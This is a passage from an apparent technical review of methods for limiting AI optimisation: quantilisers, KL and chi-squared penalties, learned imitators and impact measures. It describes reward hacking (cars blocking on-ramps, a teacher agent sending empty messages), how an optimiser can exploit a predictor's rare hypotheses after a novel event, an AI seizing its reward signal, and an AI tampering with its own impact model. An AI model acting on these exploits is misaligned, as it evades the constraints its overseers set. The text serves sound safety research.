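A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% has a KL divergence from P of log 100, or 6.64 bits. If another agent is limited only to the same divergence, its maximum probability of catastrophe, p, satisfies 16p − H(p) = 6.64, so p ≈ 0.48. The agent can therefore cause catastrophe about 48% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the quantiliser. To do this, it makes each catastrophic plan about 31,000 times as likely as under P, while the quantiliser can make a plan at most 100 times as likely.

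An agent with a KL penalty would behave in exactly this way if every catastrophic plan scored 1 and every harmless plan scored 0, with β = 0.063 giving the 48% figure. The probability of catastrophe rises from 1.5% at β = 0.1 to 94% at β = 0.05, so a designer who set β at half the right value could get a disastrous agent instead of a fairly safe one.

Under a KL budget, making catastrophes rarer under P only modestly reduces the maximum probability of catastrophe. If only one plan in 2^100 were catastrophic, the budget of 6.64 bits would still allow a 7% chance of catastrophe. Under a density-ratio bound, the maximum falls in proportion to the probability of catastrophe under P, whereas under a KL budget it depends on the logarithm of that probability.

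### Rewards with heavy tails

The problem is worse if the proxy's errors can be extremely large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under P, then for any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

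For example, suppose the probability under P that the proxy overrates an option by more than t points is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion times. An agent that produces them 1% of the time adds at least 10 points to its average error, with a divergence from P of only about 0.2 bits. Larger errors allow the same gain with even less divergence. Errors above a million points have a probability of 10^-18 under P, and raising this to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0004 bits. In the other 99.999% of cases the agent acts just as P would, so it may be no more useful than P despite its much higher score.

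This trick fails for light tails. If the probability of an error above t points is 2^-t, adding 10 points in this way requires about 10 bits of divergence, however far into the tail the agent goes.

Kwa and colleagues also show that true performance grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true value are independent under P, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence matters because the score is the true value plus the error, so the reweighting factor in the formula for Q* splits into one factor for each. Under independence, the factor for the error has no effect on the distribution of true value, which is the same as if the agent had optimised the true value directly.

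The error must be independent of the true value, not just average zero at every level of it. In a counterexample from the paper, the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad options, but options between −1 and 1 get random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors. As an agent selects more strictly on the proxy, the average true value settles at 1 or less.

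The researchers tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, but those for the larger model on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that the larger model would score unusually high. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 points, with a divergence of about 19 bits from the reference policy.

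This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also doesn't explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed over-optimisation, which light tails and independent errors should prevent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in reward models depend on the true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

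The paper's main theorem shows that bad low-divergence policies exist, but training might not find them. Developers can rule them out by limiting the reward to a fixed range, although this can introduce new errors. For instance, a trading agent that receives the minimum reward for both a large loss and a ruinous one would have no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

The paper shows that the same difficulty can arise without KL divergence, in an agent that chooses at random among options whose score exceeds a threshold, much as a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent but have a heavy enough tail, the true value of the chosen options falls back to the average under P as the threshold rises. The gains from optimisation disappear, even though a quantiliser's bound on expected cost still holds for any given q.

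### Chi-squared penalties on visited states

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which punishes large density ratios much more heavily:

χ²(Q‖P) = (average of Q(x)/P(x) under Q) − 1

Chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio itself, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm. In the heavy-tail example, raising a probability from 10^-18 to one in 100,000 adds only 0.0004 bits of KL divergence but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

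A 1% quantiliser has a density ratio of at most 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 6.64 bits. The table shows the highest probability of catastrophe in the 1,000-bit model if a designer limits each measure to the quantiliser's level.

| Limit | One plan in 2^16 is catastrophic | One plan in 2^100 is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 100 | 0.15% | About 10^-28 |
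| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 3.9% | About 10^-14 |
| KL divergence of at most 6.64 bits | 48% | 7% |

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations that the reference policy visits. A designer who picks average speed as a measure of good traffic flow, for example, is relying on such a correlation in ordinary driving. The policy must also avoid any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. The theorem then says

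true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both improvements are relative to the reference policy and are measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under it. If r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the square root is about 0.44. A policy that improves the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations must then improve the true reward by at least 0.4. If it improves the proxy by only 0.4, the bound is slightly negative and does not guarantee any improvement. If r is 0.5 instead, the square root rises to 0.87, so even a proxy improvement of 0.8 is not enough to guarantee a true improvement.

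The experiments compared penalties in five tasks. Scores in the table are true rewards, so higher is better. Scores for traffic and glucose are in thousands. The chi-squared penalty covers states and actions together, except in RLHF, where a penalty on visited states is equivalent to one on actions.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
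|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering (a toy grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Policies optimised without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every task. In traffic control, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. The KL penalty prevented the worst of these failures but gave almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In RLHF, the two penalties gave similar results. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty left most of the possible improvement unrealised.

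These figures use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a real designer could not measure. The theorem suggests a weight, but calculating it requires the correlation r. In the experiments, the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of weights, so a poor guess does less harm. This penalty is harder to implement because developers have to train another network to estimate how far the visited states have moved from the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between basing the penalty on actions and basing it on states to matter more as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations.

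### How much information a safe objective needs

Could designers avoid all this by writing a better objective? Marklund and colleagues argue that for a very capable agent they would have to supply an impractical amount of information. Their theorem covers objectives that score outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. If an agent that maximises such an objective is to avoid catastrophe on average, then

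I ≥ (1/a) · KL(s‖v)

- I is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the designer's true preferences. The designer's message, such as a set of human judgements, must be at least this long.
- a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried.
- s is the safety threshold, below which performance counts as catastrophic.
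- v is slightly more than the performance to expect from an agent that optimises an objective unrelated to human preferences.
- KL(s‖v) is the divergence between a yes/no event with probability s and one with probability v.

A simple example shows where the factor 1/a comes from. Suppose each outcome is randomly assigned to one of a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer does not know which. The objective therefore has to rank a good outcome at the top of every group. Each group requires at least KL(s‖v) of separate information, so the minimum total is a million times KL(s‖v).

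For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends heavily on v. If s is 0.5 and v is one in a million, KL(s‖v) is only about 9 bits. Even with a billion contingencies, the bound is then about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte, which a training dataset could easily supply. The requirement is impossible to meet only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all conceivable ones. That may be true of full records of the future, most of which would look like random noise, but the theorem does not prove it.

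The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about a nearly identical one. People's preferences are far more regular than this, and reward models are useful because they generalise from some cases to others.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same reward and different groups remain independent. The bound then depends on the attainability of a whole group, which can be much higher than that of a single outcome, so less information would be needed. Marklund and colleagues respond that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If an agent can reach either all of a group or none of it, the group is no more attainable than its members, and the bound stays as high as before. Their argument depends on this all-or-nothing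 assumption, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

Both theorems also assume that what people value is independent of what the agent can attain. This assumption is questionable too, since people form many of their preferences around what is possible.

### Why some optimisation beats none

The same paper proves that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent's optimisation is suitably limited. The reference is the uniform distribution over the best policies available to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences, and the agent maximises the proxy with a KL penalty for diverging from it. For any positive amount of information, some proxy with at most that much information allows the agent to outperform the uninformed policies at some strength of optimisation. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks'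 Law.

To prove it, they build a proxy from a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise, then calculate how true performance changes as optimisation begins to increase from zero. The rate of change is proportional to how much the true value varies among the reference policies. If some of these policies have a higher true value than others, the rate is positive, so a small amount of optimisation must help.

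The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and strength exist, but it gives no method for finding them, and the improvement may be small. The noise in its proxy is also independent of the true reward. For other proxies, the initial effect of optimisation depends on the covariance between proxy and true value under P. A proxy that is positively correlated with the true value helps at first, as in the three-output example, but the correlation gives little indication of when further optimisation starts to do harm.

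Marklund and colleagues mention early stopping as another way to limit optimisation. Any such limit also restricts how much good an AI can do, so they suggest letting it keep learning about human preferences while it works.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

The KL penalty is still standard in RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes it as a typical part of the method. Developers are more divided over using it in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's work, for example by comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this, which generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO normally includes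 a KL penalty and adds it directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

Many published training recipes now leave it out:

- *MiMo* (2025), on a reasoning model from the technology company Xiaomi, reports that removing the penalty let the model improve more without making training unstable.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports no over-optimisation as a result.
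- *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) and *DeepTool* (2026) both set the penalty's weight to zero.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) gives a practical reason, which is that the reference model would not fit into GPU memory alongside the model in training.

Other developers keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which trains models to unlearn information, penalises divergence from a frozen copy of the original model.

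A KL term does not necessarily keep a model near its starting point, because the reference policy can change during training. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) allows the reference to be a moving average of the model, and *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) updates its reference at regular intervals. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, but its reference was a recent snapshot of the model in training. A KL term used this way stabilises learning but does not tie the model to behaviour that people already trust.

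*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for training with a KL penalty relative to the current model. Each step multiplies each option's probability by an exponential function of its relative score. If the scores stay the same, 100 such steps have the same effect as one step with a penalty 100 times weaker. A reference that moves with the model therefore controls how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually go. The same is true of clipping, which many GRPO recipes use to limit how much the model gains from changing a token's probability in a single update.

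Developers have a reasonable argument for dropping the penalty when a program can check the answers, since there is no learned reward model to exploit. The argument is weaker for coding tasks, where a model may pass the tests without solving the problem. When developers keep a fixed reference, it is nearly always a language model, which may have learned behaviour that nobody would choose as a baseline.

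## What fails when the reference is itself learned

Even developers who completely trust a group of people cannot use those people's behaviour as P. They have to train a model to predict it and use the predictions instead. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this substitution can remove much of the protection of a KL penalty, because an AI can stay close to the predictor while behaving nothing like the people.

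### Close to the predictor, far from the person

Let T be the distribution of a trusted person's actions, P the predictor's and Q the AI's. Suppose the trusted person is a technician at a power station who can either follow the safety procedure or disable the alarm, and always follows the procedure. After training, P assigns 99.9% probability to following the procedure and 0.1% to disabling the alarm.

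| KL divergence, in bits | If the AI copies P | If the AI always disables the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Person from predictor, KL(T‖P) | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| AI from predictor, KL(Q‖P) | 0 | 10 |
| AI from person, KL(Q‖T) | Infinite | Infinite |

Training makes KL(T‖P) small. The loss is high when the predictor gives a low probability to something the person does, so the predictor learns to cover everything the person might do. Giving a little probability to actions the person never takes adds almost nothing to the loss. But safety depends on KL(Q‖T), which neither training nor the penalty controls.

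Cohen and colleagues prove that KL(T‖P) and KL(Q‖P) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(Q‖T) is infinite. The problem remains even if the person takes the bad action on rare occasions. If the technician disabled the alarm one time in a billion, an AI that always disabled it would be 30 bits from the technician but still only 10 bits from the predictor.

### Why the predictor cannot rule actions out

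A Bayesian predictor starts with many hypotheses about how the person chooses actions and gives each a prior weight. After every action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal version called Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that make such predictions, and a program of L bits has prior weight 2^-L. No computer could run this exactly, but it is a standard model of careful and open-minded reasoning.

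If T is one of the hypotheses and has prior weight w, P gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that T gives it, so KL(T‖P) is at most log(1/w) however long the sequence is. But the same reasoning applies to every other hypothesis, so P must also give some probability to sequences that the person would never produce.

New situations make this much easier to exploit. Suppose the technician has worked for twenty years without an earthquake. One hypothesis is that she always follows the procedure. Another is that she follows it until the first earthquake and then does whatever maximises the AI's proxy utility. The two have made identical predictions for twenty years, so the evidence has never changed the ratio of their weights. If the second hypothesis is 30 bits longer when written as a program, its weight was about a billionth of the first one's on her first day and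 still is twenty years later.

An AI that copied P would almost never act on the second hypothesis, but after the earthquake, an AI that maximises the proxy can adopt the behaviour that hypothesis predicts with a divergence of only about 30 bits. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the first few actions that only the second hypothesis predicts. After those, that hypothesis dominates P, and continuing adds almost nothing.

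In the model with 1,000-bit plans, where P is uniform, picking one particular plan requires a divergence of 1,000 bits from P. If P is instead a Bayesian predictor, the divergence depends on the length of the program that finds the plan, which may be far shorter than the plan.

### The theorem

Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve from this point, according to the predictor's model of the world. Then for any target v below V*, there is a policy Q with an expected utility above v and

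KL(Q‖P) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v · P(h)) + d

- K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the proxy utility (the length of its shortest program), here with no other input.
- K(E) is the complexity of a test that recognises the event.
- K(v · P(h)) is the complexity of the target multiplied by the probability P gave to the history.
- d is a constant that covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

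The theorem assumes that P is the Solomonoff predictor and that the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, is computable. The divergence covers all the AI's remaining actions, under whichever observations make it largest.

The proof generalises the earthquake example. Call the right-hand side of the inequality Δ.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected utility above v.
2. For every hypothesis in P, make a copy that gives the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the policy that the search finds.
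3. Each copy is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so it has at least 2^-Δ of the original's prior weight.
4. Since E has never happened before, each copy has made the same predictions as its original, and the ratio of their weights is unchanged. The copies together hold at least 2^-Δ of the total weight.

P therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that Q gives it, and the KL divergence is at most Δ.

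The third term can be small even though P(h) is an extremely small number. The search uses this number only to determine when to stop, and v can be any value below V*, so a rounded number will do. Ten binary digits bring v within about 0.2% of V*. If P(h) is around 2 to the power of minus one trillion, writing down the exponent takes about 40 more digits. The constant d may matter more, because such code would probably take thousands of bits in an ordinary programming language, although Cohen and colleagues call d small.

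The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about an AI with a total budget of 20 bits. But a limit of only a thousandth of a bit per action adds up to 10,000 bits over ten million actions.

The bound does not depend on how safely the trusted person behaves. An ideal agent with a budget above Δ will get more than v, even if that requires something the person would never do. This is dangerous if near-maximal scores require dangerous behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues take as their starting point. For example, an AI that maximises the sum of its future rewards might be able to keep them near the maximum only by seizing control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering.

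The proof also shows that the density ratio is at most 2^Δ for every sequence of actions. Replacing a KL limit with a density-ratio bound therefore helps a great deal, but only if the bound is tight. In the earthquake example, the bad behaviour has a probability of about 2^-30 under P. A 1% quantiliser could raise this only to about one in ten million, while an agent limited to the same KL divergence could raise it to about 25%.

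### Waiting for something new

Even if the AI starts in a familiar situation, it can imitate P until something unprecedented happens and then use its whole divergence budget. The budget limits total divergence over time, and imitating P uses none of it.

More training data makes P better at predicting the person in familiar situations, but it adds protection very slowly. The bound on divergence changes only because the remaining unprecedented events become harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that, over time, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

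Their proof uses events such as the arrival of a particular time step. After three million steps, step ten million is still unprecedented and very easy to describe. A weakness of this argument is that the next simple event could be far off, perhaps beyond the AI's working life. But Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep running into new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

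Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. With a limit of 1%, an AI can take an action 1% of the time even if that action has zero probability under P, which any finite KL limit would rule out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected utility become more likely, even if P is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

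### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, using the version that was trained only to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. P was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write.

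A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune. A weak penalty no longer constrained the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, while a strong one kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a network that kept the agent within a total KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) and four with a budget of 10 nats (about 14 bits), but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others.

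The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which the classifier scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agents used most of their KL budget in the first few messages, and staying silent after that used little more of it. Agents with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

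GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Which was better? | Which was more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats or no training | No training (88.7%) | No training (96.0%) |
| 10 nats or no training | No training (84.7%) | No training (71.0%) |
| 20 nats or 10 nats | 10 nats (82.3%) | 10 nats (85.7%) |

If an agent always produces a behaviour that appears in one conversation in 22,000 under P, its KL divergence from P is 10 nats. The researchers suspect that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence, though nobody measured the frequency. If they are right, the agents were further from the people who wrote the training data than from P, the model that predicts those people.

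When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. Yet agents with a budget of 10 nats sent empty messages about as often as before, and those with 20 nats sent them more often. A low average per token is therefore a poor predictor of how normal a long conversation will look.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a predictor into a simple and unusual pattern while diverging little from the predictor's distribution. It does not confirm the theorem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian predictor, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Language models also tend to repeat patterns in the text they are continuing, which alone might explain why staying silent diverged so little from Mixtral's predictions.

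In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen et al., one reader compared the result to adversarial images, where a tiny change to a picture fools a classifier. The reader suggested penalising divergence at several scales, for example in a summary of the conversation as well as its tokens. A silent teacher might look ordinary token by token but very odd in a summary. Nobody in the discussion had tested the suggestion.

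### An imitator that declines to act

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian predictor with a more cautious one from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the trusted person by their current weight.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything above it.
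3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, ask the person to choose the action.

Suppose an earthquake has just happened and the technician's imitator has two hypotheses left. One assigns 100% probability to following the procedure, and the other to disabling the alarm. Each action's lowest probability under the two hypotheses is zero, so the imitator asks the technician. If α is large enough to exclude the second hypothesis, the imitator follows the procedure. It doesn't disable the alarm itself in either case.

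This works as long as the true hypothesis T stays on the list. If α is less than δ times T's prior weight, T stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While T is on the list, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than T does. Since lowering the reference probabilities can only increase the KL divergence, an AI within b bits of the cautious imitator is also within b bits of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

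The drawback is that the person has to remain available. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over infinite time. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, but the number of questions may still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t meets the condition. After a million steps, it has fallen to 0.1% and the imitator has asked about 2,000 questions.

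In a toy example, an imitator learns from a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It considers about half a million hypotheses about her choices. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked her about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Clients need a restaurant at only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked at about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

A real person would be much harder to imitate. If the shortest program for T had a million bits, α would have to be below 2^-1,000,000, and the imitator would have to consider an enormous number of hypotheses. Nobody knows how to approximate this efficiently. Replacing the full set of hypotheses with several separately trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant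 hypotheses.

The method also gives up some of the benefits of optimisation. One participant in the forum discussion argued that people can often recognise a good result they could not have produced, so they can reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it uses steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this objection, since they claim only that their approach could lead to "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe.

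### Imitation without a score to maximise

Developers could also leave out the optimiser and use the imitator by itself. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human.

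Cohen and Hutter consider the objection that an imitator might learn "achieve this goal optimally" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that a rule under which people act like humans in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few is more complicated than one without the exceptions.

This is consistent with the theorem. The extra complexity makes the optimising hypothesis very improbable, which is enough to protect an AI that only samples from P. An AI that maximises a score can seek out that hypothesis, and every 10 bits of extra complexity add only 10 bits to the divergence it needs.

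Critics reply that nobody has data on what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone else, so the historical record is weak evidence of how an imitator with this power would behave. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* similarly worries that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would not be either.

### How much imitation can improve the odds

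Some AI safety researchers hope to use imitation to speed up their own work, for example by asking a language model for a research article dated 2050. Others argue that this will help mainly if a good outcome is already fairly likely.

A language model predicts what text would follow a prompt in the actual world. Suppose a very capable model assigns a 31 in 32 chance that a hostile AI will control the world by 2050. Most of the articles it predicts for that year will then be written by the hostile AI, which may pose as a human researcher to influence readers. Asking for an article from next year is safer, but that article will contain less that is new to researchers.

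Raising a 1 in 32 chance to near certainty takes 5 bits of optimisation (log₂ 32). If the chance were one in a million, it would take about 20 bits, and asking for text from a world without a takeover might not help. In most such worlds, something equally improbable, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, might have prevented the takeover, and few would contain researchers working in peace.

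Several replies try to reduce the distance that the model has to cover:

- The prompt could describe a researcher who has spent thirty years in a stable institution. The difficulty is that all the training text comes from this world, including the fiction about safer ones, so it shows only what people here imagine such a researcher would write.
- Developers could imitate thousands of today's researchers in parallel, which would be useful without any predictions about the distant future.
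- The model could imitate one researcher who relives the same short period many times and passes on written notes. Developers could check some of the predictions against the real person. This still carries some risk if a takeover could happen within that period.

Another reply is that an improbable world may not be hard to predict. A particular sequence of sunny and rainy days over several months is extremely improbable, but each day is ordinary. Developers might therefore specify a long run of ordinary events that happens to lead to a safer world. But the model might find a different explanation for the coincidence. Ten tossed coins all land heads with probability 1 in 1,024, but anyone who finds ten coins laid out heads up on a table will assume that somebody arranged them. The model might likewise attribute a convenient run of weather to a powerful AI, and predict text from a world where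 that AI is in charge.

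## Comparing the world with and without the AI

Quantilisers and KL penalties need a distribution over what a trusted person or policy would do, and a learned copy of that distribution can have dangerous gaps. An impact measure instead compares the actual state of the world with a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing, and penalises the AI for how far the two differ. This doesn't require predicting how a person would have done the task, but the designer must choose the baseline, decide what would have happened otherwise and decide which differences count.

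### A bounded goal minus a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an AI that maximises

U − β · (impact)

where U is the proxy utility and β sets the strength of the penalty. U needs an upper limit that the AI can come close to without much difficulty. If the AI got a point for every paperclip, without limit, enough paperclips could make up for any amount of damage. Suppose instead that U lies between 0 and 1, and that doing nothing has no impact. Any plan with an impact above 1/β then scores below zero, so the AI does better by doing nothing.

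The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a real probability, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let P be the probability distribution over worlds if the gas blocks the signal, and Q the distribution if the signal gets through. The chance of a blockage can be as small as the designers like, because P only describes what follows if one happens. The AI also sits in a sealed box so that people outside cannot see whether it is running, which keeps the effect of its mere presence as small as possible.

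One complication is that if the AI failed to start, its designers would probably try again, so the baseline world would soon contain a running AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest ways to make the AI disregard such attempts but do not work them out.

KL divergence cannot measure the difference between P and Q. The signal got through in every world under Q and in no world under P, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does.

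### Why the description has to be coarse

Every action moves atoms around, and the resulting differences grow with time, some becoming very large. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice rather than Bob, and Alice wins. They do not want to count this as a high impact, since all sorts of small events could have swung the result. Their measures therefore compare probabilities assessed beforehand. If the AI cannot predict how apricots will sway the voter, breakfast does not change either candidate's chances.

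Probabilities alone are not enough, because no two worlds have all their atoms in the same places. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing each world by a long list of variables and treating worlds with the same values as identical. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think the list would need millions or even billions of variables, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI only has to estimate the variables, so nobody has to measure them. The list cannot include the AI's own electricity consumption, which would reveal whether the AI was on, but it could include a whole county's consumption.

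One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination of values v:

impact = max over v of |Q(v) − P(v)|

This formula has a weakness when there are many variables, because every combination then has a tiny probability. Suppose P spreads its probability evenly over a million combinations, and the AI shifts all of it evenly onto a million other combinations. The measured impact is only one in a million. Adding up the changes in probability instead of taking the largest would solve this particular problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula.

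The list also has to catch the AI early. Once an AI controlled the world, it could set every variable to its usual value.

The coarse variables have to reflect what people care about rather than physical size. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that predicts its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and, within a billion years, alter the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass moved.

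Armstrong and Levinstein also sketch measures that do not need such a list:

- Take a large set of utility functions, and find the largest change in the expected value of any of them when an observer learns that the AI was on.
- Find out how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps fifty years later, to tell whether the AI had been on. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace at all probably had very little impact. (The formula in the paper gives the share of the evidence needed, which rises as impact falls, so a designer would have to invert it to get a penalty.)
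- Compare the general shapes of P and Q, for example how concentrated they are. The danger is that an AI might produce a Q that resembles P in shape but consists of worlds optimised for its own goal.

Under all of these measures, the AI calculates its impact with its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the AI an incentive to alter the model so that its plans look harmless. Even without tampering, the AI's idea of impact might stop matching what people mean by it as the AI learns more about the world.

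### Letting a wanted effect through

An AI with a strong enough penalty does nothing. The designers could start there and lower β until the AI does something useful, but they might lower it many times without effect and then go straight past the useful range into the dangerous one. There may also be no useful range. If people learned that the AI had done anything, the news might affect economic policy and the future of AI development, so even the smallest visible action could have a large impact.

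Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to exempt one effect from the penalty. The simplest is to ignore the AI's message when calculating impact. A random generator sends a message if the AI is off, and the AI compares only worlds in which the same message was sent. The AI then has no incentive to influence the world in any other way. The message can still be dangerous, because the penalty no longer covers it.

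A safer variation exempts a result instead of a message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random generator recommends one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The AI calculates its impact only over worlds with that announcement. Its advice must therefore lead to a world much like one in which the random pick happened to be the best stock, an event with probability 1/1,000 under P. The AI can make that result up to 1,000 times as likely, which is about 10 bits of optimisation. For a result that would almost never happen without the AI, the comparison world would be very strange, so the method would offer little protection.

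A third idea uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. The designers penalise each AI only for the impact it would have if the other were off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate would have almost no impact. Since both are on, the laser hits. This works only while neither AI can find out about the other. If the AIs were robots and met, each would have to act on an assumption it could see was false, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.

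These are thought experiments, and the paper reports no tests of them.

### Three baselines and how they fail

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made the idea concrete enough to test. At every step, the agent receives

reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where d is a deviation measure, a number that says how far the current state is from the baseline state. Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. Because the result is a penalty and not a ban, an agent can still break eggs to make an omelette if the omelette is worth enough.

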